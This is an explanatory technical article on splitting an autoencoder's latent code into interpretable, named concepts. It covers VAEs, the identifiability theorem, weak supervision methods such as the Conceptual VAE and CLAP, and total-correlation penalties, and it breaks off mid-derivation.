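# Splitting an Autoencoder's Latent Code into Named, Interpretable Concepts

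## What it means to split a latent code into named concepts

An autoencoder is a neural network that compresses its input and then rebuilds the input from the compressed version. Its encoder turns an input x, such as a 64 × 64 pixel image, into a short vector z, the latent code. Its decoder turns z back into an image x̂. Training adjusts the encoder and decoder to lower the reconstruction loss, usually the squared difference between x and x̂ averaged over the training data. Since z holds far fewer numbers than x, it can't store each pixel separately, so the loss can be low only if z captures regularities in the data.

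Engineers use such codes for compression, search and generating new examples. Someone who knew which numbers in z held an object's colour could also read the colour from the code, or change it without changing the rest of the picture. Ordinary training doesn't show which numbers these are, because the reconstruction loss only compares x with x̂ and doesn't depend on how information is arranged in z. If we apply any invertible function to a trained autoencoder's code and add the inverse to the start of the decoder, every reconstruction and the loss stay the same, but information about the colour may now be spread across every coordinate.

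A code is entangled when one dimension mixes several properties, or when one property is spread over dimensions that also encode other properties. In *Disentangling Variational Autoencoders*, Pastrana (2022) trained several models, each with a ten-number code, on 60,000 handwritten digits. Pastrana then ran latent traversals, varying one number while holding the other nine fixed. In one model, an image of an 8 became a 6 at one end of a dimension's range and a 3 at the other. In another, which also received the digit's label as an input, three of the ten numbers controlled line weight, tilt and width, and the other seven had no effect. The second result is roughly what people want when they split a code.

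### The variational autoencoder

Most of the methods start from the variational autoencoder (VAE), introduced in *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes* (Kingma and Welling, 2013). A VAE assumes that each input x is generated from a code z, which is drawn from a fixed prior p(z), usually a standard normal in every dimension. The decoder defines a distribution p(x|z) over inputs, and the encoder defines a distribution q(z|x) over codes. For each dimension j, the encoder outputs a mean μⱼ and a standard deviation σⱼ, and the decoder receives a random draw zⱼ = μⱼ + σⱼεⱼ, where εⱼ is standard normal noise. Writing the draw this way keeps the randomness outside the network, so gradients can flow back through μⱼ and σⱼ.

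Ideally, training would maximise log p(x), the log-probability of the data under the model. That needs an integral over every possible code, which nobody can compute for a neural decoder. The way round it takes a few lines, which Kingma and Welling (2019), in *An Introduction to Variational Autoencoders*, set out as follows. By the definition of conditional probability, p(x) = p(x,z)/p(z|x) for any z. Take logarithms, multiply and divide by q(z|x) inside, and average over codes drawn from q(z|x). The result is

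log p(x) = E[log p(x,z) − log q(z|x)] + KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z|x)),

where E is that average and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution lies from another. KL is never negative, so the first term on the right can never exceed log p(x). It is the evidence lower bound, or ELBO, and the gap between it and log p(x) is exactly the encoder's error, the distance from q(z|x) to the true distribution of codes given x. Splitting p(x,z) into p(x|z)p(z) gives the form that people train with:

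ELBO(x) = E[log p(x|z)] − KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z)).

The term E[log p(x|z)] rewards accurate reconstruction. With a Gaussian decoder of fixed variance, it is again the squared error, with a minus sign and some constants. The KL term penalizes codes that differ from the prior, and for Gaussians it has the closed form ½ Σⱼ(μⱼ² + σⱼ² − 1 − log σⱼ²). A dimension with μ = 0 and σ = 1 for every input adds no penalty, but it gives the decoder no information about the input. A dimension with μ = 1 and σ = 0.5 adds ½(1 + 0.25 − 1 + 1.386), or about 0.82 nats (the unit of information for natural logarithms). Because carrying information adds to the penalty, a dimension stays in use only where it improves the reconstruction term by more than it adds to the KL term.

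The dimensions of z are independent under the prior, so the penalty pushes the code somewhat towards independence. Neither term refers to colour, size or any other concept a person would name.

### Factors, concepts and components

A factor of variation is a property that varies across the data and helps determine each example. In computer-generated images, the factors are the settings of the program that drew them. A concept is a property that a person can name and recognise. Factors and concepts often coincide, and much of the literature treats them as the same thing, but they can differ in several ways.

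*Interpretability is in the Mind of the Beholder* (Marconato, Passerini and Teso, 2023) distinguishes the factors that produce an image from the concepts people use to describe it. A colour-blind observer, for example, cannot tell apart some of the wavelengths that shaped the image. Few people could name the biological factors that made an apple look ripe, but anyone can use the concept "redness", even though it caused nothing. Concepts also depend on who is asking, since a doctor and a patient need different vocabularies for the same scan.

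Concepts and factors don't have to match one to one. *GlanceNets* (Marconato, Passerini and Teso, 2022) matches each concept to a single factor, whereas *CoLiDR* (2024) builds concepts by combining several factors. Combining factors seems more realistic for a word like "sporty", which, applied to a car, probably depends on shape, height and colour. Sometimes the factors themselves can be chosen in more than one way. *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (Simon, Frossard and De Vleeschouwer, 2026) gives the example of a ball on a field, whose position can be fully described by either coordinates (x, y) or a distance and an angle.

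The distinction between factors and concepts matters in practice when the data isn't synthetic. Nobody knows the true factors of a photograph, so researchers rely on labels, which record what annotators perceive. In *Is Disentanglement all you need?*, Kazhdan, Dimanov and colleagues (2021) conclude that such labels describe concepts, even when researchers call them ground-truth factors.

A component is the part of the latent code assigned to one concept. It can have more than one dimension, and for most concepts it probably should. In *A Disentangling Invertible Interpretation Network for Explaining Latent Representations*, Esser, Rombach and Ommer (2020) estimated that a 64-dimensional autoencoder code for coloured handwritten digits needed 12 dimensions for the digit and 19 for the colour. For a classifier's 64-dimensional hidden layer, they estimated 22 for the digit and 11 for the colour.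 This makes sense because the classifier was trained to recognise digits, and colour is little help in recognising them.

The remaining 33 dimensions of the autoencoder's code form the residual component, which holds whatever the named concepts do not cover. Here it would include slant and stroke. The decoder needs a digit's slant to redraw the digit, and if the code has no separate place for slant, training will tend to push it into the components for digit and colour. Such misplaced information is called leakage. GlanceNets similarly have a block of opaque dimensions that is used only for reconstruction and is not passed to the classifier.

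### Three demands that are often run together

Kingma and Welling's 2019 introduction describes the goal of the field as finding "disentangled, semantically meaningful, statistically independent and causal factors of variation". *L-VAE* (2025) notes that several definitions of disentanglement are in use. Three demands need to be distinguished when splitting a code.

In one sense, a latent code is split when its components are statistically independent. Their joint distribution then equals the product of their separate distributions, so knowing one component doesn't help in guessing another. Anyone can check this from the code alone, without knowing what the data show. Total correlation, the divergence between the joint distribution and that product, measures how far the components are from independence.

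Splitting a code can also mean that each component carries one concept. This is about how the code relates to the world. *Mechanistic Independence* (2025) defines it formally by assigning every factor to a component and requiring each component to be a function of only the factors assigned to it. If an object's size changes but its colour does not, the colour component must not change.

The last requirement is that a person can say which concept a component carries. Marconato and colleagues imagine someone who turns a set of knobs, one for each property, and watches the code. If turning a knob changes only one component, the person can give that component the knob's name. But a component that depends on size alone could still be unreadable if its values were out of order, with large objects coded between small and medium ones. Marconato and colleagues therefore also require the component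 to rise or fall steadily with the property.

Each demand can fail while the others hold. Hair length and gender are distinct concepts, but Simon and colleagues observe that they are correlated in photographs of faces. A code that represents both accurately will therefore have two correlated components, so it fails on independence but meets the other two demands. Forcing the components to be independent would make the code less accurate. A component that tracks and can steer one concept is not necessarily separate from others, because moving it may shift them too, as *From Isolation to Entanglement* (2025) stresses. A code can also have perfectly independent components with no usable meaning. This opposite failure is the most likely to mislead, and a small calculation can produce it.

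### A 45-degree example

Suppose that images vary in two ways only, colour s₁ and size s₂, and that these are independent standard normal variables. An encoder produces the code

z₁ = (s₁ + s₂)/√2, z₂ = (s₁ − s₂)/√2,

which is the original pair of factors with the axes turned by 45 degrees and one of them flipped. Each coordinate has variance 1. Their covariance is ½(Var s₁ − Var s₂) = 0, and since they are jointly Gaussian, zero covariance means full independence. The total correlation is exactly zero. No information has gone missing either, because s₁ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and s₂ = (z₁ − z₂)/√2.

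The correlation of z₁ with colour is 1/√2, or about 0.71, and its correlation with size is the same. The squared correlation is 0.5, so z₁ accounts for half the variance of each property, as does z₂. A traversal that raises z₁ by 1 raises both colour and size by 0.71, and there is no word for that combined change.

A swap test shows the damage more clearly. It exchanges one component between two examples and decodes the results. Objects A and B below have different colours but the same size.

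| | Colour s₁ | Size s₂ | z₁ | z₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1.41 | 0 |
| B | −1 | 1 | 0 | −1.41 |
| A with B's z₁ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B with A's z₁ | 0 | 2 | 1.41 | −1.41 |

After the swap, both hybrids have the same in-between colour, and their sizes are 0 and 2. If z₁ were a colour component, the swap would have exchanged the colours and left both sizes at 1.

There is nothing special about 45 degrees except that it is the worst case. Turn the axes by any angle θ and the coordinates remain independent, while z₁ has squared correlation cos²θ with one factor and sin²θ with the other. The VAE's usual prior cannot settle the matter, because a standard normal distribution looks the same from every direction. If the encoder's σ is equal in the two dimensions, the turned code has exactly the same ELBO as the straight one, given a decoder that turns it back. (Unequal values of σ break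 the tie, since the encoder's distribution must line up with the axes.)

The example depends on the Gaussian assumption. If colour and size were instead uniform between −√3 and √3, the turned coordinates would still be uncorrelated but no longer independent, because when z₁ reaches its maximum of 2.45, both factors are at their limits and z₂ has to be 0. Independence would then identify the right axes, at least for a simple rotation. Simon and colleagues prove that a model recovers independent factors, up to reordering and rescaling, if each factor changes the image in a direction perpendicular to the others and at most one factor is Gaussian. The toy code doesn't meet the last condition because it has two Gaussian factors. Without assumptions of this sort, an impossibility theorem rules out recovering the factors from unlabelled data.

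Mixing factors is not always harmful. Marconato and colleagues remark that rotating a coordinate system gives another intuitive coordinate system. If s₁ and s₂ were horizontal and vertical position, z₁ and z₂ would be positions along two diagonals, which a person could easily name. Colour and size don't share a space in this way, so mixtures of them are harder to name. Whether a rotation makes the code hard to interpret therefore depends on what the factors mean, and we can't determine that from statistics computed on the code alone.

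### The datasets

Computing a squared correlation with colour requires knowing the colour in each image, so researchers keep using the same few image collections. *On the Transfer of Inductive Bias from Simulation to the Real World* (2019), which introduced MPI3D, gives the counts for the first three, and Kazhdan and colleagues give the values for dSprites and Shapes3D.

| Dataset | Images | Factors with known values |
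|---|---|---|
| dSprites | 737,280 black-and-white drawings of a square, ellipse or heart | All: shape, scale, rotation, horizontal and vertical position |
| Shapes3D | 480,000 renderings of a solid object in a room | All: floor, wall and object hue, scale, shape, orientation |
| MPI3D | 1,036,800 images of an object on a robot arm, in each of three versions (simple rendering, realistic rendering, real photographs) | All: object colour, shape and size, camera height, background colour, two arm joints |
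| ColorMNIST | Handwritten digits with added colour | Some: digit and colour, but not handwriting style |
| CelebA | Photographs of celebrities | None in full: people have labelled attributes such as hair colour |

The top three contain every combination of factor values, so their factors are independent by construction. This makes scoring easier, but factors in most real data are not independent. Doing well on dSprites therefore doesn't show that a method can handle correlated factors such as hair length and gender, unless the experimenter deliberately removed some combinations. CelebA has many such correlations, but the MPI3D paper describes it as suitable only for qualitative evaluation.

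### The order of work

Splitting a code begins with choosing the concepts and the labels or example pairs that define them, because the ELBO does not specify which concepts to use. One can then train a disentangling autoencoder from scratch, re-express the code of an existing autoencoder, or build a separate read-out encoder for each concept, which is a sub-network that computes that concept's component. All three methods need a way to keep each concept's information out of the other components. After training, independence can be measured from the code alone, but testing what a component means requires known factors or inspecting decoded images. The 45-degree code, for example, would pass the independence test but fail the test of meaning. Finally, a comparison between methods is fair only if they all used the same data and labels.

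## Choosing the concepts and the supervision that defines them

Unlabelled images don't supply names for concepts. At best, a network trained on them could find a dimension that follows an object's size, and a person would still have to look at that dimension and name it "size". The 45-degree example showed that the network may not find such a dimension when the factors are Gaussian. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that the same problem arises for independent factors of almost any kind.

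### The impossibility theorem

Take two or more independent factors z whose joint distribution has a density. There are then infinitely many one-to-one functions f that mix the factors completely, so that every coordinate of f(z) depends on every coordinate of z, while f(z) has exactly the same distribution as z. The proof builds f from the toy rotation, with a change of scale before and after it:

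1. Replace each factor's value by the share of values that lie below it. Each factor is now uniform between 0 and 1.
2. Replace each uniform value by the standard normal value that has the same share below it.
3. Rotate or reflect the result with an orthogonal matrix that has no zero entries. Independent standard normals remain independent standard normals.
4. Undo step 2, then step 1.

Suppose colour and size are both uniform between 0 and 1, and step 3 uses the 45-degree matrix. An object with colour 0.9 and size 0.5 becomes (1.28, 0) after step 2, (0.91, 0.91) after step 3 and (0.82, 0.82) at the end. If its size grows to 0.9 and its colour stays the same, the final code becomes (0.97, 0.50), so both coordinates change. This curved version leaves the coordinates independent and uniform, which a plain rotation would not.

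If a model's code z matches the true factors, a second model can use f(z) as its code, with a decoder that first undoes f. Both models produce the same distribution of images. Images alone therefore can't determine which model is right, so any code learned only from them must be entangled with respect to the factors of at least one of the two models. The theorem covers only priors in which the factors are independent, though a similar result is expected without that condition.

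### The 2018 experiment

The theorem places no limits on the decoder, so real networks might still favour the true axes. To find out, Locatello and colleagues tested six methods from 2017 and 2018 that change or add a penalty in the VAE's loss to encourage disentanglement. They trained each method on seven image collections, with six penalty strengths and 50 random seeds (a seed fixes the random choices in training, such as the starting weights). The resulting models, more than 12,000 in total, all had the same architecture and ten latent dimensions. The researchers then used six measures to compare each model's code with the known factors.

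On average, the choice of method explained 37% of the variance in the scores. Method and penalty strength together explained 59%, and the rest came from the seed. A good seed with a poor setting often beat a bad seed with a good setting. A user without labels would therefore need a way to recognise a good run, and the study found none. Reconstruction error, the KL term and the ELBO had no consistent relation to the scores. Settings that scored best on one dataset matched or beat a random choice on another 59.3% of the time, compared with about 50% by chance. The figure fell to 54.9% when the measure changed as well.

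These numbers are dated because they come from early methods tested on small, mostly synthetic images. The theorem still applies to any later method that makes no further assumptions.

### What the theorem leaves open

Locatello and colleagues leave open that the task can be done in practice, but conclude that it needs assumptions about the model, so that training settles on a particular solution, and about the data, so that this solution is the true one.

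One example is Simon and colleagues' result for independent factors that change the image in perpendicular directions. They also have a version for dependent factors, where perpendicular effects alone are too weak a condition. A decoder that copies its code to the output meets that condition, and with a flexible enough prior it fits any data without finding any structure. They therefore also require that every combination of factor values can occur. Temperature falls with altitude, but a heated room on a mountain is possible, so the two count as separate factors. The requirement also favours describing a ball's position on a rectangular field by x and y rather than by distance and angle from the centre, because any x can occur with any y, while the largest distances occur only in the direction of a corner.

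They tested this on synthetic data with 720 normalizing flows, which are invertible networks that model the probability of the data. Flows without the perpendicularity constraint consistently failed to recover the factors, while flows with it often recovered them almost fully and did about as well on dependent factors as on independent ones. However, the synthetic data was built to meet the assumptions, which nobody can check directly on photographs.

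Even after a perfect result of this kind, a person must still find out which dimension follows size. Agreement between training runs doesn't identify that dimension either. *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning* (2026) distinguishes consistency across runs from alignment with the true factors, and alignment requires extra assumptions about how the data arose. Supervision can fix both the axes and their names. It also often allows weaker assumptions, as *A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction* (2026) notes.

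### What can define a concept, and what it costs

| Supervision | What people must supply | Where the names come from |
|---|---|---|
| Full labels | A value of every concept for every example | The labels |
| A few labels | The same values for 100 to 1,000 examples | The labels |
| Pairs | A judgement that two examples share a property, or which has more of it | The property they compare |
| Labels of a downstream task | Labels that often exist already, such as diagnoses | A person who inspects traversals afterwards |
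| Names built into the model | Labels, and a dimension for each group of names | The labels, each with its own place in the code |

Full labels come free with synthetic images. Labelling all five factors of every dSprites image by hand would take about 3.7 million judgements.

Locatello, Tschannen and colleagues (2019), in *Disentangling Factors of Variation Using Few Labels*, asked how far 100 or 1,000 labelled images would go, and trained over 52,000 models on four datasets to find out. For dSprites, 100 images are about 0.01% of the data. One way to use the labels is to train many models without them and then pick the model that scores best on them. The other is to add a term to the training loss that ties latent dimension i to factor i:

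−Σᵢ [yᵢ log pᵢ + (1 − yᵢ) log(1 − pᵢ)], with pᵢ = 1/(1 + e^(−μᵢ)).

Here yᵢ is the factor's value, rescaled to between 0 and 1, and μᵢ is the encoder's mean for dimension i. With 100 labelled images, training on the labels beat selection in 70.5% of comparisons. On SmallNORB, a set of photographs of toys, an encoder trained on the labels alone did worse than both, so the unlabelled images also helped.

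Training on labels also did better in most comparisons when the labels were rough, whether Locatello and colleagues sorted each factor into at most five bins (64.8%) or made 10% of the values random (67.5%). With labels for only two factors, it lost its advantage at 100 images (50.0%) and regained it at 1,000 (62.6%). They therefore recommend labelling more factors coarsely rather than fewer factors precisely. This takes little effort if people can see the factors in the data, which they can't always do with scientific measurements.

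Pairs of examples suit properties that people recognise but can't easily put a value on. Shu, Chen and colleagues (2019) point out in *Weakly Supervised Disentanglement with Guarantees* that it is easier to collect photographs of different people in the same glasses than to define labels for styles of glasses. An annotator can also say which of two objects is larger without measuring either. Chen and Batmanghelich (2019), in *Weakly Supervised Disentanglement by Pairwise Similarities*, use yes-or-no or graded judgements of how similar two examples are in one respect. The pairs in *Weakly-Supervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (2020) need only share some factors, and nobody has to know which or how many. Such pairs are the easiest to collect, but they can't be used to name the factors. For an autoencoder that is already trained, two sketches can be enough to define a concept, and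 some read-out encoders take their concepts from language.

Supervising one concept doesn't always separate it from the rest. Shu and colleagues divide this separation into two properties, consistency and restrictiveness. A component for size is consistent if the object's size never changes while the component stays fixed, and restrictive if changing only that component changes nothing except size. Labels can make the component consistent without making it restrictive.

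Suppose colour s₁ and size s₂ are independent standard normals, and a model has labels for colour only. The model could learn s₁ = z₁, with s₂ = z₂ when z₁ is positive and s₂ = −z₂ when z₁ is negative. It would then match the real joint distribution of images and colour labels exactly, and z₁ would always give the right colour. But changing z₁ from positive to negative could also turn a large object into a small one. Adding labels for size solves this, because Shu and colleagues prove that if every component is consistent (fixing it fixes its concept), every component is also restrictive (changing it changes only its concept).

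### The Conceptual VAE

*The Conceptual VAE* (Shaikh, Zemljič and colleagues, 2022) presents a model designed to give words such as "red" a representation in the latent space. A conditional VAE does not represent them there, because it feeds the label to the encoder and decoder as an extra input. The Conceptual VAE instead first picks a name in each of four domains (colour, size, shape and vertical position), then draws a code z given those names, and then draws an image given z.

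Each domain has one latent dimension, and each name has its own Gaussian on that dimension, with a mean and variance that the model learns. These Gaussians replace the standard normal prior, so the ELBO becomes

E[log p(x|z)] − KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z|c)),

where c is the list of names. For an image with the label (green, medium, triangle, bottom), the KL term pulls the first coordinate towards the Gaussian for "green", the second towards the one for "medium", and so on. It also pulls the Gaussian for "green" towards the codes of green objects.

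After training on 3,000 computer-drawn images, "blue" had a mean of −0.77, "green" −0.08 and "red" 0.83, with standard deviations between 0.12 and 0.17, so the three hardly overlap. A new image gets the name whose Gaussian has the smallest KL divergence from the encoder's output, which was correct for 97% to 100% of test images, depending on the domain. The traversals are better evidence that the components are separate, since each of the four dimensions changed only its own domain in the two examples shown. High accuracy is unsurprising on such simple images and doesn't show separation.

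Many datasets lack labels in some domains. For a missing label, the model uses an equal mixture of the Gaussians for all names in that domain. The original training set had four labels on each of 3,000 images, or 12,000 labels in total. Spreading the same number of labels over more images reduced accuracy only slightly in these tests. With two labels on each of 6,000 images, test accuracy stayed at 98% or above. With one label on each of 12,000 images, it fell to 95% for size and 92% for position, and training became harder.

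The method requires someone to fix the domains in advance, and the names within a domain must be mutually exclusive. Shaikh and colleagues leave overlapping concepts, such as "red" and "dark red", to future work.

### CLAP: concepts from prediction tasks

A hospital may have thousands of chest X-rays with diagnoses but no notes on the shape of the heart or lungs. Taeb, Ruggeri and colleagues (2022), in *Provable concept learning for interpretable predictions using variational autoencoders*, introduced CLAP (concept learning and prediction) to find the features behind such diagnoses. It rests on these assumptions:

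- The label influences some features of the image, called core features, which are the concepts. Style features, such as the peculiarities of a scanner, don't depend on it.
- Given the label, the core features are independent Gaussians whose means and variances depend on the label.
- The image is a continuous one-to-one function of the core and style features.
- For some two values of the label, the variance of every core feature differs, and by a different ratio for each feature.
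- The best possible classifier is of the simple kind that CLAP uses, which in the experiments is linear.

The condition on variances rules out the toy rotation. Suppose colour and size both have variance 1 under label A, but variances 4 and 2 under label B. The two coordinates of the 45-degree code then have covariance ½(1 − 1) = 0 under A and ½(4 − 2) = 1 under B. The mixed axes therefore violate the assumed independence under B, while the true axes satisfy it under both labels. If both variances had risen to 4 under B, the covariance would have stayed at 0 and the mixed code would have remained possible.

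CLAP trains two VAEs with a shared decoder. The first VAE's encoder takes only the image as input, and a classifier predicts the label from the core features. On its own, this VAE could mix the core features without predicting any worse. The second VAE's encoder also receives the label, and the second VAE's prior has a separate set of independent Gaussians for each label value, which penalizes mixed axes. Because the same decoder must work with both codes, the first VAE must use the same axes as the second. A sparsity penalty removes unneeded dimensions.

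Taeb and colleagues state that, with unlimited data, no noise and perfect optimisation, CLAP recovers the core features up to order and scale and predicts the label as well as the image allows. Their proof assumes that a continuous one-to-one map that turns Gaussians into Gaussians must be linear, but a rotation whose angle depends on the distance from the centre is a nonlinear map that turns a standard normal into a standard normal. The proof's variance argument excludes only linear mixtures, so the claim that two label values are enough is less secure than the theorem suggests. An earlier theorem by Khemakhem and others, which Taeb and colleagues compare with theirs, requires at least 2k label values for k latent features.

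Taeb and colleagues created four yes-or-no labels for each dataset from its known factors. On Shapes3D, for example, one label was positive when the object's scale was at least 5. They trained CLAP on these labels without giving it the factor values. It predicted the labels with over 99% accuracy on Shapes3D, MPI3D and SmallNORB, and in the traversals each dimension it used for prediction corresponded to one true factor. The separation was worse on MPI3D with only one label. On real chest X-rays with 14 disease labels, people who viewed the traversals recognised heart shape and lung shape, but there is no ground truth to check this against.

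CLAP doesn't need concept labels, but people still have to name the dimensions, and Taeb and colleagues also chose the training settings by looking at traversals. Locatello and colleagues argue that such inspection is a form of supervision and that researchers should make it explicit. Training on a task also reveals only the concepts that matter for that task.

Class labels can serve a similar purpose without the Gaussian assumption. *Nonparametric Identification of Latent Concepts* (Zheng, Xie and Zhang, 2025) proves that, under certain conditions, comparing two classes separates the concepts unique to each class from the other class's concepts. For example, sharks and turtles both live in the ocean, but only turtles have shells, so comparing them separates "shell" from all the shark concepts. If the classes are diverse enough, all class-related concepts can be recovered up to order and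 rescaling. If they are diverse enough for only some concepts, those concepts can still be recovered this way.

### How many concepts and dimensions

Once the user has chosen which concepts to read or change, the number of dimensions for each depends on its structure. The Conceptual VAE gives every domain one dimension. This works well for size, where the model placed "medium" between "small" and "large" although the labels carry no order. Shapes have no natural order, but the model placed the circle between the triangle and the square, so a traversal from triangle to square passes through a circle. Hue is circular, and when Shaikh and colleagues trained on all the colours of the rainbow, the model kept their order but cut the hue circle at a point that varied between runs. Similar hues on either side of the cut then have very different codes, which a second dimension could avoid. However,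 extra dimensions leave room for leakage, so it helps to estimate how many each component needs, as Esser, Rombach and Ommer did for digits and colours.

The decoder usually needs information that none of the named concepts covers, however long the list. In the Conceptual VAE's images, the colour labels referred only to hue, while saturation and brightness varied at random. The model had two "slack" dimensions for such variation, which together form a residual component. CLAP reserved 20 dimensions for style and 10 for core features. A residual component can still contain information about named concepts. One of the Conceptual VAE's slack dimensions held some information about size, even though size had its own dimension.

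### When concepts are correlated

Suppose that 1,000 portraits show 450 women with long hair, 50 women with short hair, 50 men with long hair and 450 men with short hair. A component meant to encode hair length that encodes gender instead will still predict hair length correctly for 900 of them. Only the other 100 can expose the mistake. Adding more labels of the same kind helps slowly, because nine in ten go to portraits that don't help distinguish the two concepts. Collecting or oversampling the rare combinations is more efficient, as is using pairs of portraits that share hair length but differ in gender. Accuracy on the rare combinations should also be reported separately.

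An accurate code keeps such correlations, and Shu and colleagues' definitions of consistency and restrictiveness allow for them. The definitions hold some components fixed and draw the others from their distribution given the fixed ones, so rare combinations stay rare. However, the definitions become weaker as the correlation grows. If every woman had long hair and every man short hair, a component for gender would also satisfy the definitions for hair length.

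CLAP and the method of Zheng and colleagues allow concepts to be correlated only if the label accounts for the correlation. Wings and feathers occur together across animals, but Zheng and colleagues treat them as independent once we know the animal is a bird. This assumption is less plausible for X-rays, where a patient's build could affect both the heart and the lungs whatever the diagnosis.

If some combinations of concepts never occur, the condition of Simon and colleagues fails, and labels may not help either. Two concepts whose labels always agree cannot be distinguished from the data alone. The options are then to find or generate examples in which they differ, or to give them a single component.

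## Training a standard disentangling autoencoder and naming its dimensions

A user who has few labels, or none yet, can train an autoencoder whose loss favours a separated code and look for the concepts among its dimensions afterwards. The usual starting point is the β-VAE, which Higgins and others introduced in 2017. It changes the VAE's objective by a single number, β:

E[log p(x|z)] − β KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z)).

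At β = 1 this is the ELBO. A larger β increases the penalty on information carried by the code. In *Understanding disentangling in β-VAE*, Burgess, Higgins and colleagues (2018) trained an ordinary VAE (β = 1) and a β-VAE with β = 150 on images of a blurred spot that varied only in horizontal and vertical position. The ordinary VAE spread position over four dimensions, and in places a small step along one dimension made the spot jump. The β-VAE used two dimensions, and the spot moved smoothly.

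Limiting how much information the code can carry also affects which factors it includes. Burgess and colleagues gave a decoder the true factors of dSprites images, with noise added to each, and raised the permitted KL term from 0.5 to 25 nats during training. Below 5 nats, the model kept only position. It added scale at about 6 nats, then shape, then rotation. Position comes first because a small error in it makes many pixels wrong. Someone who needs a dimension for rotation therefore can't set β too high, even if a high β separates the other factors well.

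### Splitting the divergence term

The KL term compares the code of one input with the prior, so it isn't obvious why a heavier weight on it should separate factors. Averaging it over the dataset makes this clearer. Let q(z) be the distribution of codes over all inputs, and q(zⱼ) the distribution of dimension j alone. Since the prior is a product over dimensions,

log [q(z|x)/p(z)] = log [q(z|x)/q(z)] + log [q(z)/∏ⱼ q(zⱼ)] + Σⱼ log [q(zⱼ)/p(zⱼ)].

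The added terms cancel, so this is true for any z. Taking the average over inputs and their codes gives the split that Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Isolating Sources of Disentanglement in VAEs*, use:

average KL = I(x; z) + KL(q(z) ‖ ∏ⱼ q(zⱼ)) + Σⱼ KL(q(zⱼ) ‖ p(zⱼ)).

I(x; z) is the mutual information between input and code, or how much information the code carries about the input. The middle term is the total correlation. The last term measures how far each dimension's own distribution is from the prior.

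In a two-dimensional Gaussian code, for example, suppose the encoder's noise has variance 0.2 in each dimension, and its means vary over the dataset with variance 0.8 and covariance 0.6. Each dimension of the code then has variance 1, so each dimension's mismatch with the prior is zero. The correlation of 0.6 between the dimensions gives a total correlation of −½ ln(1 − 0.36) = 0.22 nats. The mutual information is ½ ln(0.64/0.04) = 1.39 nats. These add up to 1.61 nats, which equals the closed-form KL term.

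With β = 4, the penalty on this code rises to 6.44 nats, of which 5.55 are for information and 0.89 for dependence between the dimensions. Most of the increase therefore penalizes information that the decoder needs.

### FactorVAE, β-TCVAE and DIP-VAE

Three methods from 2017 and 2018 add a penalty on dependence and leave the price of information alone. FactorVAE, from Kim and Mnih (2018), in *Disentangling by Factorising*, subtracts γ times the total correlation from the ELBO. Nobody can compute this quantity exactly during training, because q(z) is a mixture with one part for every training input. FactorVAE estimates it as follows:

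1. Encode a batch of inputs, which gives samples from q(z).
2. Shuffle each dimension separately across another encoded batch. Each dimension keeps its own distribution, but the links between dimensions disappear.
3. Train a discriminator, a small classifier, to output the probability D(z) that a code is unshuffled.
4. Average log [D(z)/(1 − D(z))] over the unshuffled codes. If the discriminator is accurate, this equals the total correlation.

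The autoencoder and the discriminator train together. β-TCVAE, the method of Chen and colleagues, has an equivalent objective but needs no second network. It estimates the density of each code zᵢ from the M inputs in the current batch, out of N in the dataset:

log q(zᵢ) ≈ log [(1/(NM)) Σⱼ q(zᵢ|xⱼ)].

The weighting is needed because a code usually has a high density under the input that produced it and almost none under the others. A plain average over a random batch would usually miss that input and come out too low. The weighted estimate is still biased. Mathieu, Rainforth and colleagues (2019), in *Disentangling Disentanglement in Variational Autoencoders*, warn that common estimates of the closely related divergence between q(z) and p(z) are highly biased unless batches are very large.

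DIP-VAE, introduced by Kumar, Sattigeri and Balakrishnan (2017) in *Variational Inference of Disentangled Latent Concepts from Unlabeled Observations*, pushes the covariance matrix of the code towards the identity matrix, which avoids estimating densities. It computes the covariances from the current batch and penalizes the squares of the off-diagonal entries and the squared distance of each diagonal entry from 1, weighting the two terms separately. DIP-VAE-I applies the penalty to the encoder's means, so every dimension has to vary with the input. If there are more dimensions than factors, one factor may be split across several dimensions. DIP-VAE-II applies the penalty to the sampled codes, which include noise, so a spare dimension can consist of noise.

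| Method | Weight on information | Weight on total correlation | Weight on mismatch with prior | Computing the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| β-VAE | β | β | β | Closed form |
| FactorVAE | 1 | 1 + γ | 1 | Discriminator on shuffled codes |
| β-TCVAE | 1 | β | 1 | Weighted sum over the batch |
| DIP-VAE | 1 | 1, plus a penalty on covariances | 1, plus a penalty on variances | Covariance matrix of the batch |

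DIP-VAE's extra penalty is on covariance, which measures only linear dependence. It would therefore miss the 45-degree code for uniform factors, but a penalty on total correlation would detect it.

Kim and Mnih found that their method gave better disentanglement than the β-VAE for the same loss of model quality, and Chen and colleagues found the same for theirs. The size of the advantage is less certain. Simon and colleagues retrained the three models with ten seeds each and scored them with several measures, including the mutual information gap (MIG). For each factor, MIG is the difference between the information in the best and second-best dimensions, divided by the factor's entropy. It is 0 if the top two dimensions are equally informative and 1 if a single dimension holds all the information about the factor and the others hold none. On dSprites, the average was 0.11 for the β-VAE, 0.16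 for FactorVAE and 0.18 for β-TCVAE, with a standard deviation of about 0.07 for each. On Shapes3D, the averages were 0.23, 0.30 and 0.29, with standard deviations from 0.13 to 0.24. Changing the method therefore improved the score by no more than the usual difference between seeds, which fits what Locatello and colleagues found in 2018.

### Why the dimensions line up with factors at all

None of these penalties can rule out the 45-degree code when the factors are Gaussian. Mathieu and colleagues proved that with a standard normal prior, rotating the code leaves the β-VAE objective unchanged for every β, as long as the encoder can output any covariance matrix. The impossibility theorem also gives no reason to expect β-VAEs to find the right rotation, yet they recover recognisable factors much more often than a random rotation would.

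Rolínek, Zietlow and Martius (2018), in *Variational Autoencoders Pursue PCA Directions (by Accident)*, trace this to a simplification in the encoder, which outputs one σ for each dimension and no covariances. The noise it adds is therefore independent across dimensions. People chose this form because it is easy to compute, but it makes the loss higher for some rotations of the latent code than for others.

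To see why, suppose changing colour by one unit moves the image a distance a in pixel space, and changing size by one unit moves it a distance b in a perpendicular direction. If colour and size each have their own dimension, the encoder's noise adds an expected squared error of a²σ₁² + b²σ₂². For small σ, the KL term depends on the noise only through log σ₁ + log σ₂, so a fixed KL budget determines the product σ₁σ₂. The error is lowest when aσ₁ = bσ₂, where it equals 2abσ₁σ₂.

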